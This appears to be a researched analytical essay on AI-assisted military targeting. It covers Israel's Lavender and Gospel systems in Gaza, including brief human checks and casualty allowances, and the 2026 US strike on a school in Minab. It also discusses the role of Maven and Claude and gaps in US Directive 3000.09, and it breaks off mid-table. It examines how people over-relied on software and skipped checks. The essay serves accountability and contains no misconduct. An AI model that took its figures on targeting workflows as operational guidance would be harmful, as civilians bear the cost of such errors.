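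The Post's sources describe more variation, with vetting taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration. One source thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said soldiers "sometimes cut all the work". Another confirmed that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

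These accounts are compatible if practice varied from unit to unit and week to week. They make it hard to dismiss the 20-second check as an invention, but they do not show how common it was.

Lack of staff only partly explains the short checks. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the army's target centre. Reviewing each of the 430 targets struck per day for an hour would have occupied about 18 people at any time, and five hours each would have taken about 90. The soldiers had other duties and also had to review targets that the army did not strike, so five hours was probably unrealistic, but an hour looks feasible. An officer who defended the short checks told +972 that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

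To check targets, soldiers obtained real-time photos of people in their homes and used face recognition to compare them with known Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming whether these people were still active in the group. Senior commanders, who had less information than analysts, received reports that did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not tell which recommendations needed closer scrutiny.

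### How officers estimated who was at home

A limit of 15 or 20 civilians protects people only if someone knows how many are in the building. Analysts spent a lot of time working this out in previous wars, but in this one they relied heavily on a formula, which Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. If activity suggested that half the residents had left a sector, officers assumed that half had left every building in it, so they counted five people in a house that had ten before the war.

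A soldier told the Post that his unit had used similar software for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It showed a green light if occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb. For a block of flats that had 60 residents before the war, 25 percent occupancy would mean a forecast of 15 people, which is within the reported limit for one junior fighter. If half the remaining residents have no working phone, 30 people are inside. If displaced relatives have moved in, there could be more than 60.

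Such errors were likely, because power and network cuts were frequent, young children do not carry phones, and families crowd together in wartime. A source quoted in a +972 article, republished by Green Social Thought, said that his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. In the model's terms, k for that strike was much higher than the officers who approved it believed.

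The army says it uses a variety of methods, and the Post reported that its software also analysed drone footage, so some forecasts were probably better than the formula alone would give. Just Security argues that Israeli drones could have looked at almost any building in Gaza within minutes, and that relying on the formula broke the duty to take feasible precautions. It anticipates the reply that in the first days the army had no time to get a better estimate, and that a rough one was better than none.

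That reply is plausible for a strike on a rocket crew about to fire, but much weaker for a strike on a man asleep at home. One officer told +972 that his unit knew a target was at home at 8 p.m. and that the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Seven hours was enough time to check again whether he was there. Three sources had witnessed a strike on a family home that the target had already left.

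The army also reportedly stopped assessing strikes on junior targets, except to ask the air force whether it had hit the building. Because the army did not count the dead, it could not tell whether its forecasts of deaths were too low or whether it had identified the wrong people as targets. Just Security cites media reports that American officers and some people in the Israeli army had warned senior officials that the method was inaccurate.

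### Which bombs, and whether anyone was warned

Three of +972's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs to kill junior fighters marked by Lavender, to save expensive ones. If the man lived in a high-rise, the army would leave him alone, because hitting one flat required a costly "floor bomb". If he lived in a building with only a few floors, officers could destroy all of it. Using cheaper bombs on junior fighters raised k.

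In December 2023, CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 percent of the Israeli air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The IDF told the Guardian that a clear majority of the munitions it used in strikes were guided, and that aircraft computers calculate a precise release point for the others. The two statements can both be true, and neither shows which munitions hit the homes of junior fighters. Guidance affects only where a bomb lands, so a guided 900-kilogram bomb that hits the intended house can still kill everyone in it.

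Israel had chosen smaller bombs before. In 2002, it dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of the Hamas military leader Salah Shehade. The strike killed him and more than a dozen civilians and caused a public uproar. The next year, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders to spare the civilians in the building, and the leaders escaped.

Warnings can save civilians but also let the target escape. In earlier rounds of fighting, the army often fired a small "roof knock" at a building to make residents leave before the main strike. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said the army had stopped doing this in this war "where there is an enemy". The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* describes an Islamic Jihad commander who survived a 2014 attempt on his life after getting warnings meant for civilians. When the army targeted him again in this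 war, it gave no warning, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The army says it gave other warnings when circumstances allowed, including more than 25,000 live phone conversations by late November 2023.

Dropping the warnings also made older target files less reliable. Half of the 2,687 targets the army bombed in the first five days were what it called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. People who had compiled such files told +972 that nobody had worried about civilian deaths because the army would empty the buildings first, so the expected death toll was always zero. +972 found at least two residential towers that the army had bombed without warning. If no evacuation takes place, a file that assumes one is as misleading as a file with old intelligence.

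### The army's account

In its fullest explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF denies that its systems choose targets or that it uses them to break international law. The IDF says a binding procedure for all intelligence officers requires a trained human analyst to identify every target and check that it meets the legal definition, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, with advice from other professionals.

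The army says that an analyst examines the basis for each of Gospel's suggestions and looks at additional sources where relevant, and that staff regularly update and verify the data in Lavender. It says neither system can be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate the system is. The army argues that both reduce errors by making relevant, current information easier to find.

The army also denies using fixed allowances for civilian deaths. Its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and do not permit approval by category. It told the Guardian that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive, that commanders must be judged on what they knew beforehand, and that it rejects any claim that its policy was to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blames Hamas for putting fighters and weapons in homes,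 hospitals, mosques and schools. +972's sources partly agreed about Hamas, but said there was no military activity in most of the homes they bombed to kill a particular person.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | Officers' testimony | Army's position | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores how likely a person is to be a militant | Cross-references intelligence in a database | Inspection of the software and its output |
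| Who checks a name? | At times, an officer who confirms only that the target is male | An analyst who examines each target independently | Logs of which files reviewers opened, and for how long |
| How many bystanders may die? | A fixed number, depending on rank | A separate judgement for each strike | The orders and the strike files |
| Did anyone check who was at home? | Often only with a formula | Yes, using a variety of methods | Forecasts compared with the names of the dead |

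The army's and the officers' accounts conflict in large part because the army describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. If some units ignored a strict procedure, the army's account could be accurate about the written rules without showing that they protected anyone.

The army's claims about the software are harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But in a recording +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli intelligence AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the system in 2021 to identify Hamas missile squad commanders. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. On November 2, 2023,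 the army itself praised Gospel for using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". These statements strongly support the officers' account of what the systems can do, but not their account of how carefully anyone checked the output.

An independent audit could test how officers checked Lavender's names with a fairly small sample. If officers had approved even 5 percent of the names without other evidence, a random sample of 60 files would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. The army has not allowed such an audit. Human Rights Watch sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published *Gaza* some months later.

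### Later changes, and Lebanon and Iran

The army tightened its rules from November 2023. It halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets, according to Reuters, but the rules remained far more permissive than before the war. The new limit of 10 civilians was twice the top of the prewar range.

+972's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure. It had also destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced nearly everyone, so the systems that linked people to addresses no longer worked well. The sources disagree about when the practice peaked. One said it lasted only a week or two and ended because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. Others said the army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks into the war and expanded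 the list some weeks after that. Nobody can estimate how many people died in Lavender strikes without resolving this disagreement.

Some strikes still killed very large numbers of people under the tighter rules. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* lists an attack on al-Mawasi in July 2024 that killed 55 to 150 civilians and two to 12 fighters.

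There is much less evidence about Israel's rules in other wars. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* noted that Israeli strikes in Lebanon initially matched the pace and intensity of those in Gaza, and warned that a higher tolerance for civilian harm could become normal. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi describes how headquarters, pilots and ground troops shared the same data during the later campaign in Iran and Lebanon. His account shows that the army kept investing in speed and coordination, but not how many bystander casualties officers could accept or how they checked targets.

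### Did the toll come from the software or the rules?

The casualty figures alone are not enough to settle this. By the ceasefire of late November 2023, Gaza's authorities had counted about 14,800 dead, including about 10,000 women and children. The Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. If both figures are right, at least 80 percent of the dead were civilians. The share would be higher if some of the militants' bodies were in collapsed tunnels and not counted among the 14,800.

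The army says that Hamas controls the health ministry and that the ministry's data are full of inconsistencies. +972 found that the ministry's totals differed little from Israeli estimates. Crawford (2025), in *Human Toll in Gaza*, puts the number killed and injured over two years at 236,505, more than a tenth of the pre-war population, and cites research suggesting that the ministry may have significantly undercounted violent deaths. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and even a perfect list of civilian dead would not show which were bystanders and which were on a target list by mistake.

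The order of events suggests that the army's rules explain the early deaths better than Lavender does. The army loosened the rules on October 7 and at first worked from a bank of targets it had compiled over years. By the fourteenth day, the dead already included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. The army reportedly approved Lavender for general use around then. If that date is right, Lavender's errors cannot explain most of those deaths, although the army already had another AI system, Gospel, available.

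A comparison with the 2014 war also suggests that strikes became deadlier as well as more frequent. In 2014, Israel hit between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days, and 20 families lost ten or more members. In the first five weeks of the new war, it hit 15,000 targets, and at least 312 families lost ten or more. The number of targets rose by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.8 and the number of such families almost 16-fold, so losses on this scale were about six times as common per target. Some of the increase must have come from displaced relatives sheltering together, and some families may have lost members in several attacks. But a faster supply of targets would not by itself have made the strikes on each target so much deadlier.

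B.'s account is the most direct evidence of how the limit on permitted deaths affected attacks. When the limit fell to five, his unit found it hard to attack men at home with their families, although it had the same software. When the limit rose, these attacks became possible again.

The error model gives the same answer for strikes on homes. Suppose each strike kills ten bystanders, as in an example one of the officers gave, and reviewers catch no errors. The formula then becomes N(k + e). With a 10 percent error rate, 1,000 strikes would kill 10,100 civilians. If the army removed the wrong names and struck nobody in their place, 9,000 would die. If it kept the imperfect software but allowed an average of only one bystander death per strike, 1,100 would die.

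David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took a similar view in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), saying that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since outsiders had not seen the systems.

The software mattered a great deal because it increased the number of targets. Former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi contrasted its 100 targets a day with the 50 a year that analysts had once produced in Gaza. Officers who had served in 2014 and 2021 told +972 that the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets within weeks at 100 to 200 strikes a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported more than 22,000 targets in this war by mid-December. An order allowing 20 civilian deaths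 for any junior fighter would have had far less effect if the army had been able to identify only a few hundred such fighters.

Some supporters expect the extra speed to save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that finding enemy capabilities faster would make a war shorter and less deadly. This could be true if destroying a limited number of weapons ends the fighting. But in Gaza, the army kept widening its target list as it ran out of targets, and people were still being killed two years later.

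B. said he also preferred the machine because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may well have distorted judgement after October 7, and several officers told +972 that the mood was vengeful. But the army was in the same state of shock when it decided how many relatives could die with each man on the list, and using the software did not make that decision any calmer.

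## The United States campaign in Iran and the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the deadliest known US strike of the war. The strike occurred because the US target database still listed the building as part of a naval base. In Gaza, by contrast, much of the death toll resulted from how many bystanders the Israeli army let officers put at risk.

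### Rules and staff before the war

The Pentagon last reformed its practice on civilian harm after another misidentification. In August 2021, a US strike in Afghanistan killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, according to Lawfare. A year later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It gave the combatant commands specialists in civilian harm and set up a centre to support them. It also called for "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind a target before an attack. The red teams were the measure most obviously relevant to a case like Minab, because they could have asked whether the description in an old file was still true.

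Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, cut back much of this. The Pentagon moved that year to close the centre and the office that ran the plan, although Congress had written the centre into law. Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, reportedly had one civilian-harm specialist left. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken that person about 83 hours.

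Hegseth also wanted fewer limits on force. In February 2025, he dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and reportedly gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. That September, he told generals and admirals that US forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". In January 2026, he promised an "AI-first" strategy, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

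The Pentagon has not published its rules of engagement for Iran, and a speech doesn't establish what commanders were ordered to do. Outsiders don't know how many bystander deaths a commander could accept there, or how senior an officer had to be to approve a given strike.

The staff cuts cannot explain how the school got onto the target list, because the entry was already wrong in 2019 and stayed wrong while the 2022 plan was in full force. The shortage of targeting staff also predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the newspaper's investigation.

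The cuts could still have removed a last chance to catch the mistake. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Congressman Thomas Massie's resolution to impeach Hegseth notes that the strike came after Hegseth moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has shown that the missing specialists would have seen this file.

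### A thousand targets on the first day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, by O'Connor's count. That is about 400 a day after the first day, close to the 430 a day that the Israeli army reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. The two militaries may count differently, since a target can be one radar or a whole compound.

Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the highest-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans always make the final call on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran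 war*.

Cooper's assurance is consistent with what is known about Minab, where officers set the coordinates and senior commanders approved the strike, but the missiles still hit a school. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate.

By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". There is no public evidence that US commanders responded by loosening the criteria for targets, as the Israeli army did in Gaza, but a force that can strike 400 targets a day will soon have to decide whether to do the same.

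### How the school became a target

The school building once belonged to a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By the time of the strike, a wall had separated the school from the compound for about a decade, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Crust News. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Truth International adds that the school was painted bright blue and pink and had sports fields.

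Cooper nevertheless told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which had made the investigation "complex", as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. Both descriptions could be accurate if the school had its own walled plot within or beside the base. The school's location would matter a great deal in a damage estimate for a strike on the base, but it would not make the school itself a lawful target.

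In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the authoritative database staff use to develop targets. This account comes from press reports, and 25 senators repeated it in a US Senate letter (2026) to Hegseth and Cooper.

The missing link at Minab was part of a wider problem. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, MIDB, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder describes. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

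In the following years, staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). He asked why the analyst's concerns had been ignored, but the Los Angeles Times account suggests that the note never reached commanders. The Pentagon needs to connect the databases if nobody read the note, or set a rule on who must answer an analyst's objection if people read it and dismissed it. The public accounts also don't establish whether later reviewers missed the school in new images or simply confirmed the old file.

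The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, several years after the wall went up and around the time the analyst spotted the change. Their age therefore can't fully explain the mistake, because a careful look at pictures from that year could have revealed it. Using them was still a serious breach of good practice, since they were about 28 times as old as the 90-day standard for damage estimates. It is unclear whether the damage estimate for Minab used the same images as the target file.

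Officers at Central Command set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a preliminary finding from the New York Times quoted by Futurism. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had the wrong intelligence and thought the building was an arms depot. One of its sources said there had at first been "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Two Israeli officials told the paper that US forces had not discussed or cross-checked the target with the Israeli army, which was fighting alongside them.

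The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Cohen reported this in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

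The commanders could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that US doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

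According to Crust News, two Tomahawk cruise missiles then hit the school in the morning, during classes. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* refers to at least one missile. The experts, members of a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. They rejected the idea that a stray missile or a blast in the neighbouring compound had caused the damage.

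Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the building. The mission found that US forces were reckless because they had not checked the target thoroughly enough to learn what the building was, but it did not accuse anyone of knowing that it was a school. The missiles apparently hit where officers had aimed them, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped. The Trump administration dismissed the report.

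The time of day made the mistake much deadlier. An arms depot endangers its neighbours about equally at 3 a.m. and 11 a.m., but a school is empty at night. A commander with no urgent reason to destroy the building that morning could have scheduled the attack for the night, when the same wrong entry would probably have led to very few deaths. Commanders have less freedom to wait in the opening hours of a war, when planners want to hit many sites before the enemy can react.

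A casualty limit would probably not have stopped the strike either. US damage estimates largely miss people inside a misidentified target, so the casualty forecast for a supposed depot on a military base could have been close to zero. Central Command has not published its estimate for the strike.

### How many people died

The reports give death tolls ranging from 156 to 182. Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report from March, gave at least 165 civilian deaths; some later figures were higher and others lower.

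| Source of the figure | Where it appears | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed, March | Michigan Public | At least 165 |
| Iranian officials, May | Stewart and Zengerle | More than 175 children and teachers |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian state media | AP | 168 people, most of them children |
| Press reports, July | US Senate letter | At least 175, including about 120 children |
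| Minab prosecutor's final count | Crust News | 156, including 120 pupils |

One version of the state media figure gives 168 as the number of children killed, and the other gives it as the total number of dead. One of them may be based on a misreading of the original.

The prosecutor's count is the most credible. It lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, which adds up to 156. This is lower than the figures other Iranian officials had given, even though an Iranian official has an interest in a high number. The UN mission appears to have accepted the count. According to AP, the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, and 22 of them died at Lamerd, which leaves 156 at Minab.

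By the same count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

The mission found that missiles scattering tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out that attack.

As at Tokhar, one wrong entry killed far more people than the simple error model assumes. A commander can learn little about this danger from an average misidentification rate. A building that housed sailors ten years ago can hold a hundred children now, so an army that has to limit its checks should start with large buildings and old files.

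### What part did the software play?

People began to suspect AI within days, partly because the Pentagon had just quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside Maven. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. According to Futurism, officials told the paper that bombing the school was ultimately "human error", regardless of what the investigation found.

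Albergotti gives the fullest version of that defence, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound at Minab was a fixed site, so planners would have taken it from a list Central Command had built over decades, whereas AI currently helps more with unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information. An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

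The first part of the argument is convincing. The building was on the list long before the military had language models, and there is no public evidence that any model mistook the school for a depot.

The second part assumes that someone would have used the software for the right job. By Albergotti's account, human reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and, if they notice an anomaly, send the target for a computer comparison of old and new images. The tool that could best have detected the new wall was therefore available only after a person had seen something odd. A language model given only the target file might also have confidently repeated the old description.

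Later reporting complicates the defence. Albergotti wrote in March, before the investigators had submitted their findings, and relied partly on what the military normally does. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the investigation blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite photographs and excessive reliance on AI. Officials can accept this finding and still speak of human error, because it was people who relied too heavily on the software. But "humans, not AI" is a poor summary, because the software may have given people a reason to stop checking.

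None of the public accounts explains what the overreliance consisted of. Planners may have expected Maven to bring all the relevant intelligence together. An officer looking at its shared map could easily assume that it included a remark by another US analyst. Alternatively, a high place on a ranked list may have made an old entry look current. Both explanations fit the known facts, but no direct evidence supports either.

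| Stage | What is on record or credibly reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the building | The entry was out of date by 2019 | What later reviewers looked at |
| Choosing targets for the first day | Maven helped identify priorities | Whether it ranked or recommended this building |
| Presenting the file | The databases contained warnings about old intelligence | Whether Maven displayed them |
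| Approving the strike | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Whether an AI recommendation influenced them |

Kaine describes the target lists for the opening strikes as preselected, and Albergotti's sources say the same about fixed sites. The Decoder cites earlier reports, now widely repeated, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the lists were preselected, "suggested" probably means that the software sorted or prioritised entries people had already made, not that it discovered targets such as the school. That role is still important because it can determine which of thousands of old files a commander acts on first.

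Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. If a command ran such a check on 13,000 entries and it flagged 5 percent of them, ten analysts could review the 650 flagged entries in about eight working days, at one hour per entry. The check would miss schools that appear on no public map, and many of the flags would be false alarms, but it would probably have caught the Minab school, which was in public listings.

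Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### Whether the pace made a skipped check more likely

The two sources who told Cohen about "expediency" provide the best evidence that it did. They linked the decision to bypass the warnings directly to the rush for targets. Both are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published the findings that could confirm their account.

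A good objection is that the school was a fixed building on a prepared list, and nobody had to decide about it in seconds. The 25 senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war, which should have left time to recheck old files. The Minab strike also resembles strikes from slower campaigns without Maven, such as the 2017 attack on the former bakery at Tabqa.

The pace can still matter if commanders set a number of targets before they know how many entries are reliable. Suppose that 600 entries have current intelligence and that ten analysts, spending 48 minutes on each old entry, can recheck another 100 in an eight-hour day. A force that can strike only 100 targets a day never needs an unchecked entry, but one that wants to strike 1,000 on the first day is 300 short. It can either strike fewer targets or use unchecked entries that may be wrong.

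On these invented figures, the shortage would disappear if the analysts started three days earlier, and two weeks of preparation would let them recheck 1,400 entries. That supports the senators, because it suggests that analysts could have checked enough targets in advance even if time was short on the day. The real figures could be much less favourable, since the list may have held many thousands of entries and commanders may have changed the plan late.

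Secrecy could also have reduced the number of people who could check targets. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command had increasingly restricted access even to basic planning details that the services used to share. One complained that this stopped different parts of the military from covering "each other's weaknesses". A smaller group of planners is less likely to include someone who remembers that a site became a school, though the sources did not say that secrecy kept anyone from seeing the Minab file.

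The scale of the opening attack probably encouraged commanders to accept old entries. Without the capacity that Maven added, they would have had less use for doubtful ones and might have waited days to strike a building of little urgency. They did not have to use all of that capacity. A rule against striking any flagged entry until an analyst had rechecked it would have kept the school off the list, however fast the strikes came.

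Such a rule could have given Iran time to move or fire weapons, because some of the flagged sites it would have spared on the first day must have been real bases, launchers or depots. This objection is strongest for missiles that threatened US forces or nearby cities, and weak for a storage building, particularly one whose presence on the list had puzzled some of the people involved. A commander could have exempted confirmed launchers from the rule and applied it to every other flagged site.

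### The investigation

President Trump at first said that Iran had hit the school. He maintained this in March after footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran is not known to have. By then the military had strong reasons to think otherwise. AP (2026) reconstructed the strike and found that the military had evidence against his claim almost immediately. Cohen reports that within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which indicated that US forces were responsible.

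The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, that included interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to the preliminary findings by arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the investigation's report to Central Command in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was nearing its end.

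Central Command never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said the military almost always carries out this stage after a noteworthy strike. They also said Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from the interviews, so only a handful of officers could see it while others were still launching strikes on Iran.

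A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Central Command had kept the report since April because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. One of the sources insisted that both reviews could have gone ahead together. Although an outside investigator is a better judge of fault than the agencies that supplied the data, that is a poor reason to keep the lessons from officers who were choosing the next targets.

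The DIA also had reason to be cautious. In 2025, its assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undercut Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the programme, and the Pentagon later fired its director, General Jeffrey Kruse. The agency had made that assessment without being specifically asked. Cohen's first source said senior leaders did not want a repeat.

On October 15, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay private until after the congressional elections on November 3. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, called for its release the same day, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). Five days later, a reporter asked Hegseth what he would say to the families. "There's still an investigation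 ongoing, and when it's time to release it, we will," he replied, in a clip that Rupar (2026) posted.

The Pentagon had still not published the findings as of November 26, after the elections, according to O'Connor. Trump had said in July that he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report".

The delay matters beyond Minab because the warnings about old intelligence also applied to other potential targets, and commanders reportedly approved other strikes despite them. The Minab mistake was noticed because children died and the missile was recognisable, but a strike on a wrongly listed workshop or house might attract no attention. Investigators could estimate how common such errors were by checking a random sample of the 13,000 targets against recent images and local records. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of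 the targets were wrong, though a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 130 wrongly chosen places.

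## What military doctrine says about delegating targeting judgement to software

The best-known US policy on military AI, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. The Maven Smart System ranks and displays targets but leaves the attack to people, so it falls largely outside the directive. Other US rules govern the strike that follows, but none of the published ones sets a maximum error rate for targeting software or a minimum time for an officer to review its output.

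### Directive 3000.09

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the whole Department of Defense, from the offices that buy weapons to the combatant commands that use them. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular ship is semi-autonomous. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

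The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the current version came out. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long an autonomous weapon may search for enemy tanks, without seeing each tank before the weapon fires.

The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit its data sources. The military services certify that operators have the right training, and combatant commanders may use the weapon only in ways that fit its testing and approval.

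Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, a category that Patriot and Aegis appear to fit. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

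On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, NSPM-11, aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update should also ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The 90 days ended on September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

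The yearly review could be an improvement. The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the directive's first version, from 2012, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. But the same order reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed writing the 2023 policy into law, Small Wars Journal reports.

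### Software that only recommends targets

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, a program that puts a truck at the top of a list for a pilot to bomb is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. This is true even if the program uses the same image model, and makes the same mistake, as a drone that finds and bombs the truck itself, which is a weapon system.

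A lawyer could argue that the directive covers Maven. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons draw an operator's attention to potential targets and rank the selected ones. Maven does similar work, and its users can send a strike order from the same screen. But even if Maven counted as part of a weapon, the combination would still be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets. It would have to meet the testing and design standards but would not need the senior review.

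Suppose software scores everyone in a city, and a commander approves 1,000 targets with one signature without opening any of their files. How the 2023 definitions apply depends heavily on what "selected" means. The table applies them to four versions of the case.

| What the commander approves | What carries out the attacks | Likely status | Senior review? |
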